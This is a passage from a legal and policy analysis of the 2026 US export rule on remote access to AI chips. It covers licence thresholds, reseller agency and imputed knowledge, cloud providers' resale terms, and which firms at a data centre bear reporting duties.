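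BIS can also require a licence regardless of what a company already knows. Under an "is informed" provision, it can notify a company that particular items, or shipments to particular persons or destinations, need a licence. It can impose the same requirement on everyone by amending the regulations. A company that receives such a notice cannot rely on the argument that its own checks found nothing.

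Data centres that provided a "significant" volume of computing to companies from restricted countries before the rule was published must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cautions that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this transition period. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance.

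### What BIS learns about users

Under this rule, nobody has to send BIS a regular list of the people or companies that use a data centre. Private firms keep most of the information, and the documents that do reach the agency serve narrower purposes.

| Document | Who provides it | Who receives it | Remote users it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on KYC checks | Data centre | Supplier; BIS if it asks | Customers with owners in restricted countries |
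| Monthly shipment report | Supplier | BIS | Only renters who count as end users |
| Recommender-system report | Exporter | BIS | Probably the company that the system serves |
| Licence application | Firm that ships or holds the chips | BIS | In practice, the company whose use requires the licence |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | Firm that believes it broke the rules | BIS | Those involved in the violation |

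The monthly reports are part of the separate licence requirement for five countries, which applies regardless of how the buyer uses the chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) links that requirement to concern that traders were diverting chips to China. The reports cover only shipments that are exempt because their recipients are American, so BIS gets its most regular information about hardware going to American companies. The exemption does not affect section 744.24, so a US cloud company in Malaysia that rents 400 B200 chips to a Chinese company still needs a licence for that use.

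Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need a licence, with an exception for transactions among approved entities. The Emirates' inclusion probably reflects a separate change, since Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates. That change does not extend the monthly reports to a sixth country.

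Outside licensing, BIS is most likely to learn about a particular remote user through the recommender-system exclusion. A "commercial recommender system" only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. If a Chinese online shop rents 500 B200 chips only to decide which shoes to show each visitor, no licence is needed, but the exporter must report the arrangement. If the shop also uses the chips to write product descriptions, it loses the exclusion, because the definition leaves out systems that generate new content. Unless the exporter can check what runs on the chips, it must rely on the shop's account.

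BIS can also learn about users from licence applications. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) changed how BIS reviews some applications and amended Part 748 of the EAR, which covers what applicants file. Any duty in Part 748 to disclose remote users would apply only to firms that seek a licence. A data centre that rents 300 B200 chips to a Chinese company stays below the threshold, so it has no application or report to file.

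This leaves BIS with less routine information about cloud businesses than the annual certifications in the 2024 proposed cloud rule would have provided. Under the rule in force, BIS would usually have to ask a supplier for a data centre's checks, and would need a reason to choose that supplier.

### The invented chain under two different tests

In the hypothetical chain, a Singapore reseller rents 400 of the US cloud company's 1,000 chips in Japan for a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent. The test depends on the start-up's parent, not its place of registration, and indirect access through a reseller counts. The start-up's use is 14.4 million aggregate TPP, which is over the threshold.

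Which firm needs the licence depends on timing. If the reseller's deal is already in place and the supplier knows about it, the supplier must obtain a licence before shipping. By the wording of the control, that licence must cover all 1,000 chips, not only the 400. If the start-up becomes a customer after delivery, the cloud company must obtain the licence, even though it is American. If the start-up was already using the chips before 19 November 2026, the cloud company falls under the 90-day provision.

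The result is much less certain if the cloud company knows only the reseller. The cloud company may truthfully report that its customer, the reseller, has no Chinese owners, in which case it and the supplier may both lack "knowledge" of the start-up's Chinese parent. The reseller is more likely to know about the parent, but it holds no chips. BIS could argue that the reseller is the "other party making the transfer", but WilmerHale describes the duty as falling on those who possess the hardware or are responsible for it, and a firm that resells login access does not obviously fit that description. The prohibition thus covers the arrangement, but there may be no firm that both clearly has the duty and knows about the parent.

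The API platform's 100 chips are too few to cross the threshold, whoever buys its service.

BIS also applies a second test, which it says has existed since 2023. It reads section 744.23 of the EAR as requiring a licence for chips destined for a data centre when a company from a restricted country is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". This threshold is a share of the data centre's capacity, while section 744.24 uses an absolute amount. The start-up uses 400 of 1,000 chips, or 40 percent, so it is below the threshold. With 501 chips, the start-up would exceed it.

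Because one test is a share and the other an amount, they catch different arrangements. The examples below assume that all the chips are B200s in one data centre:

| Chips used by the restricted company | Chips in the data centre | Aggregate TPP used | Share of capacity | Over 12 million (§ 744.24) | Over 50 percent (§ 744.23, as BIS reads it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 14.4 million | 40% | Yes | No |
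| 200 | 300 | 7.2 million | 67% | No | Yes |
| 600 | 1,000 | 21.6 million | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.6 million | 10% | No | No |

It takes fewer chips to meet the 50 percent test in a small data centre than in a large one. The result also depends on what counts as one data centre. If the start-up's 400 chips were in a separate hall and BIS treated that hall as its own data centre, the start-up's share would rise from 40 to 100 percent even though it used the same chips.

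The 50% Affiliates Rule is separate from this test and concerns ownership. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 to extend export restrictions on certain listed companies, such as those on its Entity List, to foreign companies they own at least half of. BIS then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). That suspension ended ten days before the remote access rule took effect, so the Affiliates Rule applies again unless BIS has extended the suspension. If it does apply, and a listed parent owns at least half of the start-up, the start-up faces the same restrictions on buying chips as its parent. The Affiliates Rule alone would not settle whether the start-up may rent chips, because it does not define what counts as an export.

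### Data centres inside the United States

The start-up could rent the same 400 chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. BIS refers in its preamble to data centres "wherever located", but National Law Review points out that a "transfer (in-country)" must take place within a foreign country. The provision on customer checks also concerns foreign data centres.

This result is strange if the concern is what a Chinese company can compute, since the company gets the same capability from a data centre in the United States or abroad. It makes more sense as a limit of export law, which starts from goods that cross a border and lets BIS attach conditions to a chip when it leaves. The 2024 proposed cloud rule would have covered domestic data centres too, but without it BIS controls remote use more tightly abroad than at home. This may also push some foreign business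 towards data centres in the United States, where US police and courts can more easily obtain a provider's records.

### How much is "significant"?

BIS refers to a "significant volume" of computing power throughout its preamble. This causes little trouble for new shipments, because section 744.24 sets a figure. The phrase is harder to apply in the 90-day provision for existing data centres. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not specifically defined "significant" there but appears to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. On that reading, an operator that provides 10 million TPP to a Chinese company would probably be safe.

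A more basic problem with the same provision, according to WilmerHale, is that BIS does not specify which existing prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. If a data centre has rented 400 chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 and the use never changes, it is hard to identify a transfer that would need a licence. The stated penalty, "future export restrictions", suggests that BIS would rely mainly on cutting off new chips. A data centre that plans to buy newer hardware would therefore have much more reason to comply than one that expects to keep its present machines until they wear out.

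### Rereading the 2023 rule

The 50 percent test has drawn the sharpest criticism because BIS applies it to past deployments. BIS says that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 for data centres that mainly serve a company from a restricted country, and that any firm in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition existed all along without anyone noticing.

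BIS's position and the advice of 2009 and 2014 can both be correct. The advice covered whether a firm that rents out computing capacity exports something to the renter. It did not cover whether a firm that ships chips to a new data centre ships them "for" the only company that will use them. If a Chinese company commits in advance to rent every chip in a Malaysian building, it is natural to say the chips are for that company.

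The argument is weaker for a company that uses 51 percent of a shared data centre, and its weakest point is fair notice. The January 2025 text of section 744.23 shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew how to tie a control to location, since its provision on supercomputers applies to machines in, or destined for, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The 2023 wording did not tell firms to measure the share of a data centre that one renter used. An exporter that relied on BIS's published advice could reasonably object to a penalty based on a percentage that the agency announced three years later. Firms must still choose between disclosing past sales, which means accepting a disputed reading, and risking an investigation.

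### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale observes that the agency now appears to regulate a service, remote access provided by non-US firms, as well as the export of chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted new legislation if it already had the authority.

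The request is not conclusive, because an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it has. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. It argues that a company that cannot buy these chips without a licence should not be able to get the same computing power in bulk by using chips in someone else's building. BIS also says the rule brings protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

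BIS's legal case is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will serve a Chinese company, because the supplier is exporting goods and BIS has long attached conditions to how a buyer will use them. Its case is weaker when the chips are already abroad and the operator only changes its customers. BIS then relies on the definition of a transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. That definition fits a machine tool that moves from making car parts to making missile parts. It is debatable whether renting time on a computer to a new customer changes the computer's end use in the same sense, particularly after years of advice that selling computing capacity was outside the regulations.

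A court might not settle this soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions, so a company would probably have to argue that the agency exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Foreign data centre operators may prefer to apply for licences or drop customers rather than sue, since they depend on US chips for future growth. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

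On 1 December 2026, Jones Day and Holland & Knight both treated the rule as in force. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of the comments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the president has spoken of restricting US companies' operation of data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

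## Agent, principal or independent seller

In the hypothetical chain, the Singapore reseller may know that the start-up has a Chinese parent, while the US cloud company that holds the chips may not. Whether the law treats the cloud company as knowing this too depends on whether the reseller is its agent. If the reseller sells on the cloud company's behalf, it is an agent, and its knowledge can count as that of the cloud company, its principal. If the reseller buys compute and resells it for its own profit, it is usually not an agent, and the cloud company is responsible only for what it knows itself.

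### What makes a firm an agent

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow, agency arises when a principal shows that it wants an agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees. The agent has a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit and can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract that binds the principal.

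DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, treats control and loyalty as essential to agency. DeMott, a law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, illustrates control with a case about the travel website Priceline. Users of its "Name Your Own Price" service chose dates, an area, a minimum hotel quality and a price. Priceline then looked for a cheaper room in its own inventory and kept the difference. A federal appeals court held that Priceline was not its users' agent, because after bidding they had no say in how it found the room or what it paid. Legal control includes the right to give further instructions after the initial request. A start-up that orders 400 B200 chips in Japan at a maximum price, and then waits, is in much the same position as Priceline's users.

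The parties' own labels do not decide whether a firm is an agent. The High Court of Australia observed that "agent" in business often means a dealer who has no principal and sells a particular brand on its own account. Some courts give more weight to an express disclaimer. DeMott describes a case under Minnesota law in which a supplier of temporary workers sued a customer after the management company between them became insolvent. The customer's contract with the management company disclaimed any agency, and the court gave effect to the disclaimer. It also found that the customer did not control the management company and that the suppliers knew whom they were dealing with. A disclaimer in a reseller's contract is useful evidence, but a court may still examine how the firms behave.

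A principal is disclosed if the other side knows whom the agent is acting for. It is undisclosed if the other side believes that the agent is acting for itself. An undisclosed principal and its agent are normally both parties to any contract that the agent makes with the principal's authority. If the Singapore reseller were secretly the start-up's agent, the cloud company could have a contract with the start-up without knowing that the start-up existed.

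### When an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's

Imputation is the legal term for treating a principal as knowing what its agent knows. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector whose agent buys land for her. The agent learns that someone else has an unrecorded claim on the land and does not tell her. The law treats the collector as if she had known, so the claim survives the purchase.

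The fact must be material to the agent's duties, but the agent need not have passed it on. DeMott's explanation is that many principals would rather not hear bad news, and their agents know it. If an agent's silence protected the principal, both would benefit, and an outsider could rarely prove that they had an understanding.

The law also imputes to a principal the facts that its agent has reason to know. DeMott imagines an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building, recognises them as a sign of termites and does not look further. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider's sales agent who sends a customer's invoices to a holding company in Beijing has reason to ask who owns the customer.

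An agent who never inspects the building has no knowledge of its condition to impute to the seller. But if the seller owed the buyer an inspection and left it to the agent, the seller is liable for the agent's failure to do it. Likewise, a cloud provider with a legal duty to identify users would be responsible if it left the checks to a sales agent who did none.

Some exceptions could help a cloud company. An agent's knowledge does not count against the principal if passing it on would breach a duty of confidentiality to someone else, as when a lawyer learns a fact from another client. The cloud company could argue this if its sales agent had promised the start-up confidentiality. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes another exception, for knowledge that an agent gains through conduct entirely adverse to the principal.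 This exception would probably not apply if a sales agent took a bribe to hide the Chinese parent, because the cloud company would still earn the rent.

English courts also consider where the agent learned the fact. In an 1884 case, a company secretary discovered on the day of a relative's funeral that someone had a claim over shares in the company. The court refused to treat the company as knowing this, because he had not learned it on company business. Most US courts would ask only whether the fact was material to his job. The difference could matter if Singapore law, which grew out of English law, governed the reseller's contract.

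The law normally attributes an agent's knowledge to its principal, but not the principal's knowledge to the agent. DeMott notes that some courts have departed from this rule under regulatory statutes. One court was willing to attribute to a debt collector its client's knowledge that the debtor had a lawyer, since creditors could otherwise get around the statute by not telling the collector.

These rules developed mostly in private lawsuits, so their use in export enforcement is less certain. The EAR's definition of knowledge does not mention agents. A court would almost certainly impute an employee's knowledge to the company, because a company can know things only through the people who work for it. BIS would have a harder case with an outside sales agent, although the debt-collection example suggests that courts may adapt imputation to keep a regulation effective.

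### Five kinds of middleman

An independent reseller buys and sells on its own account. A court decision about barley sales, available on Justia, quotes the signs of such a seller from the second Restatement of Agency. The most important is that the seller receives a fixed price, whatever it paid. It also acts in its own name, takes title to the goods and runs an independent business. Time on a chip has no title to transfer, so price and independence matter more for compute.

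A direct promise from the manufacturer to the buyer does not make the dealer an agent. In *Banker Brothers*, a car manufacturer gave its warranty directly to the buyer, but the dealer paid the manufacturer, took title and delivered the car. The US Supreme Court held that the dealer had bought the car and resold it.

A sales agent finds customers for the cloud provider, which contracts with them itself and usually pays the agent a commission. A buying agent works for the user. The customs case *Rosenthal-Netter*, available on Midpage, lists factors for recognising a genuine buying agent, including the importer's right to control the agent, whether the agent runs an independent business mainly for its own benefit, and whether the importer could have bought directly. The last factor would count against a start-up that used a middleman because cloud providers would refuse its Chinese parent,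 even if the start-up controlled the middleman completely. But a court deciding who rented a server might give that factor little weight because it comes from customs valuation.

A broker brings the two sides together and may act for either, both or neither. Auction houses, for example, act for the seller and, in a limited way, for an absent bidder who leaves an order. Under the Restatement, anyone who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each principal so and disclose facts that would reasonably affect its judgment. A compute broker acting for both sides would ordinarily have to tell the cloud company that the start-up's parent is Chinese. If the cloud company said it did not want to know, the broker would be excused from telling it, but the broker's knowledge could still be imputed to the cloud company.

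A nominee puts its name on the account for a user who keeps control. If the nominee follows the user's instructions and keeps the user's existence secret, it is usually the agent of an undisclosed principal.

| Middleman | Provider's customer | Whose knowledge may count as whose |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reseller | The reseller | The reseller's counts only as its own |
| Provider's sales agent | The user | The agent's counts as the provider's |
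| User's open buying agent | The user | The agent's counts as the user's |
| Broker | The user | Depends on whom the broker acts for |
| User's secret nominee | The nominee on paper, and the user in law | The nominee's counts as the user's |

A duty to report account holders covers the user without any extra provision if the reseller is the provider's sales agent, because the user then has a contract with the provider. If a nominee holds the account, the user may legally be the provider's customer, but the provider has no way of knowing this. If the reseller is independent, the duty doesn't cover the user unless the law extends it beyond the account holder. BIS tried to do this with the foreign reseller provisions of the 2024 proposed cloud rule, and does it with the words "to or for" in the 2026 remote access rule.

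### Resale terms at Amazon and Microsoft

Large cloud companies' contracts often combine these roles. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells through distributors, which sell to resellers, which sell to users. Under its programme terms (AWS, 2021), either the user has its own AWS account, or the distributor holds the account and the reseller gives the user a login. An older Microsoft reseller agreement resembles the first arrangement.

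| | AWS, user's account | AWS, distributor's account | Microsoft, older agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose terms govern the user's access | AWS's | The reseller's | Microsoft's |
| Company name on record | User | Distributor | User, from details the reseller supplies |
| Who bills the user | Reseller or distributor | Reseller | Reseller |
| Who holds the master login | User | Distributor, unless it passes it on | User, who gets it through the reseller |
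| Who can cut off access | AWS, and the distributor if the settings allow | Distributor, as account holder | Microsoft or the reseller |

Under the 2021 terms for both models, the distributor must send AWS a monthly report, even when AWS does not bill the users. For each account in the programme, the report gives the user's company name, e-mail domain and location, along with the reseller's name. If the terms still apply, AWS can learn who uses an account that bears only the distributor's name. The required details do not include the company's owners, so a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent would appear only as a company in Singapore.

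AWS also requires a reseller to have the user's written authorisation, and an e-mail address that the user issued, before opening an account in the user's name. A reseller that opens an account without them agrees that the account is its own. This gives AWS a clear counterparty but does not identify who is using the machines.

AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) states that resellers and distributors "are not agents of AWS for any purpose". But the user must give them access to its account "as your subcontractor or agent". A reseller can therefore sell compute on its own behalf while managing the user's account as the user's agent. Courts accept such divided roles. In a case that DeMott describes, an Italian wine producer appointed two people to choose importers, and they chose their own company. When the company later withheld money to cover the cost of defective wine, the court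 found that the two had not breached their duty as agents, because they were agents only for choosing importers.

Payment records are a weak guide to who the user is in these programmes. AWS holds the distributor's billing and tax details even for accounts that belong to users. In November 2025, AWS extended this split between who pays and who holds the accounts with Billing Transfer, which lets a partner handle payment for many customers while each customer manages its own group of accounts (AWS, 2025). If a user pays through a reseller, the payment details that the 2024 proposed cloud rule called for would identify the reseller.

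A user can have a direct contract with AWS even when a reseller supplies the login. For example, AWS's licence terms, as copied on a Dutch reseller's site, bind users to AWS as well as to the reseller. That contract licenses use of the service but does not itself open an account, so it is unclear whether the user would be AWS's "customer" under the 2024 proposal, whose definition of the term depends on a contract for an account.

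Resellers may describe the relationship differently from AWS. In SoftwareOne's *AWS Account Resale Models*, a reseller claims to own "the legal relationship with AWS" and requires ownership of the account that pays the bills. The claim is accurate for the paying account, but according to AWS's guide, a user with its own account has a separate contract with AWS. An official relying on the reseller's description could look for the customer in the wrong place.

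Microsoft's older agreement lets the reseller set its own prices and requires it to pay Microsoft even if the user does not pay. Both terms suggest that the reseller is an independent seller. Yet each user must accept Microsoft's own agreement, and Microsoft may reject any proposed customer. The reseller must promptly report known or suspected violations. Microsoft also limits the length of the chain, because a reseller may supply another reseller only if Microsoft has authorised that firm to join the programme.

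The same agreement makes it harder for investigators to get information from the reseller. If police ask for a customer's data, the reseller must direct them to the customer and may disclose the data only when the law compels it to. It must also notify the customer of a compulsory demand unless the law forbids this. These terms protect customers' privacy but could alert a dishonest customer to an investigation.

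Microsoft (2019) introduced a newer contract, the Microsoft Partner Agreement, in September 2019. A distributor's copy of Microsoft's terms disclaims any agency or fiduciary relationship and bars each side from making promises for the other. Microsoft's current help page, *CSP documents and learning resources*, nevertheless refers to partners that place orders "on a customer's behalf". The phrase could describe a buying agent, but it is weak evidence of agency unless the customer has a right to direct the partner. For one product, Azure Partner Shared Services, Microsoft treats the reseller as the customer, so the identity on record is presumably the reseller's.

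### The parties that export law names

Export officials use different roles, which the EAR define around a physical shipment. A principal party in interest is a person who receives the main benefit of the transaction, normally the seller or the buyer. Other parties help deliver the goods or receive them.

| Role in the EAR | Who fills it | In the invented chain |
|---|---|---|
| Principal party in interest | Normally the seller and the buyer | Chip supplier and US cloud company |
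| Forwarding agent | Person in the United States whom a principal party authorises to arrange the export | The supplier's freight company |
| Intermediate consignee | Agent that helps deliver the goods to their final recipient | A Japanese customs agent, for example |
| Ultimate consignee | Principal party abroad that receives the goods | The cloud company's operation in Japan |
| End user | Person abroad that receives and ultimately uses the goods | The cloud company's operation in Japan |

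The Singapore reseller and the start-up have none of these roles, because neither receives a chip. The reseller is not an intermediate consignee either, since it does not help deliver the hardware.

Normally the US seller is the exporter. It decides whether the shipment needs a licence and applies for one if so, and it or its forwarding agent files the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System. If the foreign buyer arranges the export through its own US agent, the deal is a routed export transaction under the regulations. Suppose a Japanese cloud company bought the chips and hired a forwarder in Los Angeles. The forwarder would usually make the filing on the buyer's authority, using some information from the US seller. The seller would still be responsible for the licence unless the Japanese company accepted that responsibility in writing. If it did, the forwarder would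 become the exporter and would have to obtain any licence.

This fits computing power badly, because the forwarder would have to assess who rents time on the chips, though it may have no dealings with the data centre after delivery. The seller must pass on any information it knows will affect the licence decision, so a seller that knew about Chinese renters could not use a routed export to withhold that information. If neither the seller nor the forwarder knew, they would depend on the data centre's answers.

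Renters may also change after the chips arrive. The filing system records goods as they leave the United States, so a Japanese data centre that takes on a new renter a year later has no new shipment to file. BIS covers such changes as transfers, but its filing roles do not extend to them.

The definition of "end user" can determine whether a shipment needs a licence. In Legal 500's wording, the five-country rule's exemption for American recipients depends on the headquarters of the "ultimate consignee or end user". Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to an American AI developer. The shipment may qualify for the exemption if a renter can be the end user, but it needs a licence if only the company that receives the hardware can be. A broad definition that helps BIS find Chinese renters might therefore also help exporters qualify for the exemption when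 the renters are American.

### Settling a reseller's status

For a particular account, these questions are most useful in the following order:

1. Does the user have its own agreement with the cloud provider for the account? If so, the user is the provider's customer, whatever role the reseller plays.
2. Who can give the reseller instructions while it arranges or runs the service? If nobody can, it is probably independent. If the provider or the user can, and the reseller has agreed to act for that party, it is probably that party's agent.
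3. Who gains or loses if the price changes? A fixed resale price suggests a sale on the reseller's own account, while a commission suggests agency.
4. What does the reseller know about the user, and is it free to pass that on? This matters for imputation only if the reseller is an agent.

Suppose the Singapore reseller rents 400 chips from the cloud company under a wholesale contract at $2 per chip per hour, and charges the start-up $2.60. The account is in the reseller's name, and the reseller must pay for the chips even if the start-up leaves. The start-up has no agreement with the cloud company, and neither firm can tell the reseller how to run its business. The reseller keeps the margin of $240 an hour and bears the risk, so it is an independent seller.

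The cloud company's customer is then the reseller. Even if the reseller's director knows that the start-up's parent is headquartered in Shanghai, agency law does not treat the cloud company as knowing it. BIS would need other evidence, such as an e-mail that mentions the parent, or signs that the cloud company deliberately avoided learning the facts.

Now suppose the cloud company appoints the same reseller as its sales representative. The cloud company sets the price at $2.60, pays the reseller a 5 percent commission, tells it which prospects to approach and requires it to ask about their owners. The start-up signs the cloud company's terms and gets its own account. The reseller is the cloud company's agent, and the start-up is the cloud company's direct customer.

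If the director learns about the Shanghai parent under this contract, the fact is material to the reseller's duties, and a court could impute that knowledge to the cloud company even if the director never mentioned it. Because the start-up's use is over the licence threshold, the cloud company could then have both the duty to obtain a licence and the knowledge that triggers it. Under the wholesale contract, one firm might have the duty and another the knowledge. The cloud company could still argue that the reseller owed the start-up a duty of confidentiality, or that common-law imputation does not extend to export rules.

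The start-up gets the same 400 chips under either contract, so a cloud company that worries about imputed knowledge has a reason to choose wholesale. But it would have to give up some control over the reseller. If it disclaimed agency but still set the reseller's prices, paid it by commission and directed its sales calls, a court could still decide that the reseller was its agent.

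## Landlords, server owners and operators

In the hypothetical chain, the US cloud company owns and runs the servers in Japan. At many sites, several firms split these roles. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the computing equipment inside, provide its logical security, and have access to the computing power. Logical security means controls on software and networks, such as passwords, firewalls and encryption keys.

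Suppose a pension fund owns a building in Norway and hires a property company to manage and guard it. A leasing company owns the 1,000 chips inside and leases them to a cloud company, which rents out time on them. The cloud company uses another firm's scheduling software, which assigns each user's job to particular chips at particular times. If that firm runs the software as an online service, its engineers may be able to add or remove users, although the firm owns nothing in the building.

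### Who can let a user in

In colocation, where tenants bring their own servers, the landlord decides who may walk in, but the tenant decides who may log in.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer has a whole server to itself and usually installs the operating system and creates the accounts, so it can admit users the provider doesn't know about.

In a managed GPU cloud, the provider also runs the operating system, scheduling software and login system. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips most AI developers use.) The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* notes that cloud companies often manage the data centres that house AI hardware, so this arrangement covers much of the market.

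A marketplace matches owners of spare chips with renters. Typically, each owner installs the marketplace's software, and the marketplace creates the renter's account, takes payment and sends the work to a suitable machine. The owner may see only the renter's account number.

| Arrangement | Who owns the servers | Who can admit or remove a single user | Who can only cut off a whole machine or tenant |
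|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord, through power or network cables |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider | Customer | Provider |
| Managed GPU cloud | Provider or a leasing company | Provider, and the customer for its own staff | Landlord, if separate |
| Marketplace | Many separate owners | Marketplace | Each owner, for its own machines |

### Five tests for the responsible host

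A legislature could make the chips' legal owner responsible for reporting. Ownership is easy to prove from an invoice. In the Norwegian example, however, the leasing company would have to report, although it may never have dealt with a user.

A rule that makes whoever possesses the servers report is convenient for inspectors, who can visit a site and count machines. In colocation, both the landlord and the tenant could be said to possess the servers, because they are in the landlord's building but often in a locked cage to which the tenant holds the key.

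Operational control means running the machines from day to day. The firm that has it usually holds the access logs, but it can be hard to tell which firm has control when a contractor maintains the servers and another firm runs the scheduling software.

A rule that requires reports from whoever can grant access places the duty closer to the user, but several firms may have that power at once. The cloud company can create an account for a reseller, the reseller can issue logins to a start-up, and the start-up's administrator can add staff. The rule therefore has to specify how far down the chain the duty goes.

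Payments leave bank records that help show who deals with whom. They are less useful for deciding who is responsible, because every firm in the chain gets paid, including the electricity supplier.

If a Chinese company uses a marketplace to rent eight B200 chips from each of 50 owners, it has 400 chips, or 14.4 million aggregate TPP, while each owner supplies only 288,000. A title test would make all 50 owners responsible, though each is far below the 12 million threshold in the 2026 remote access rule. A test based on operational control or access would make the marketplace responsible. Under the 2026 rule, the combined total would count towards the threshold only if the 50 sites were "linked data centres". That is plausible if the marketplace's software balances work across them as one system, but less plausible if the renter connects the machines itself.

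### California's operator test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed that August, placed a duty on any "person that operates a computing cluster". It defined a cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had data-centre links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That capacity is roughly equal to 22,000 B200 chips at eight-bit precision.

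The duty would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that generally meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, e-mail address and telephone number
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
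- repeat these checks before each use by a returning customer
- keep the IP addresses, dates and times of access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or operate models

The bill would have applied these checks to American customers too, whereas the 2024 proposed cloud rule exempted most of them. But the bill did not require operators to identify a customer's owners or a reseller's clients. A reseller would probably have passed the identity check by giving its own name and an honest description of its business.

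The legislature did not define "operates". A colocation landlord can stop a tenant's training run by cutting the power, so the shutdown duty alone would not rule out treating it as an operator. But its tenants' users log in to machines that the landlord does not run, so it is poorly placed to keep access records. The more natural reading is that these duties fell on the cloud company.

Fines were small for companies of this size. A first violation would have cost at most $50,000, less than 0.05% of the cost of any training run above the $100 million line. Later violations could have cost $100,000 each, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General could also have sought a court order.

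Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### Reporting the cluster, not its users

Executive Order 14110 used a wider test. It directed Commerce to require people and organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

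BIS proposed a permanent version, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September 2024. US persons would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they had carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. They would also have had to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days.

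The listed questions concerned models, their security and the results of safety tests. None concerned a cluster's customers, although BIS could have added topics. BIS left customers out because it was acting under the Defense Production Act, which it uses to collect information on whether American industry can meet defence needs. It wanted to know what computing capacity existed, and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

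BIS did not define "possess" either. If a leasing company bought 25,000 B200 chips and a cloud company ran them, the leasing company would have acquired the cluster and the cloud company might have possessed it, so both could have had to report. Duplicate reports do little harm when officials are counting clusters, and they are better than a gap. But if the same wording governed user checks, each firm might assume the other was doing them.

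The revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the instruction behind this proposal too, and BIS does not appear to have finalised it.

### The chip owner as applicant

BIS came closest to dividing duties among the firms at one site in its data-centre authorisations. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported in October that BIS was extending its "validated end user" programme to data centres. Approved sites could get advanced chips faster, after a review in which BIS might require detailed information about their customers.

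The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme into two types of authorisation, according to Mondaq (2025). A universal authorisation let companies from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries. A national authorisation was open to companies from a wider range of countries and covered specified locations up to a set scale.

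According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the owner of the chips had to apply for authorisation, and any other firm that operated them needed its own. An owner that could not certify compliance with every guideline had to name the other firms involved and obtain assurances from them.

This gave landlords a role without requiring them to apply. The security guidelines ruled out windows in the server area and required either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A tenant could hardly promise to meet these requirements without the landlord's written agreement. The rule also allowed an authorised company to use the chips only at its "own facility", which fits colocation awkwardly. BIS expected different firms to own the building and the chips, so it probably did not mean that the tenant must own the building, but the wording was ambiguous.

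BIS would have learned some users' names through this programme. An applicant for a national authorisation had to list the data centre's current and potential customers, unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented it. After approval, it had to send BIS a list of current customers twice a year. Holders of universal authorisations did not have to send these lists, but they had to check end users and keep records for five years. If a customer was a reseller, the list would have named the reseller but not the reseller's own customers, unless BIS asked for more.

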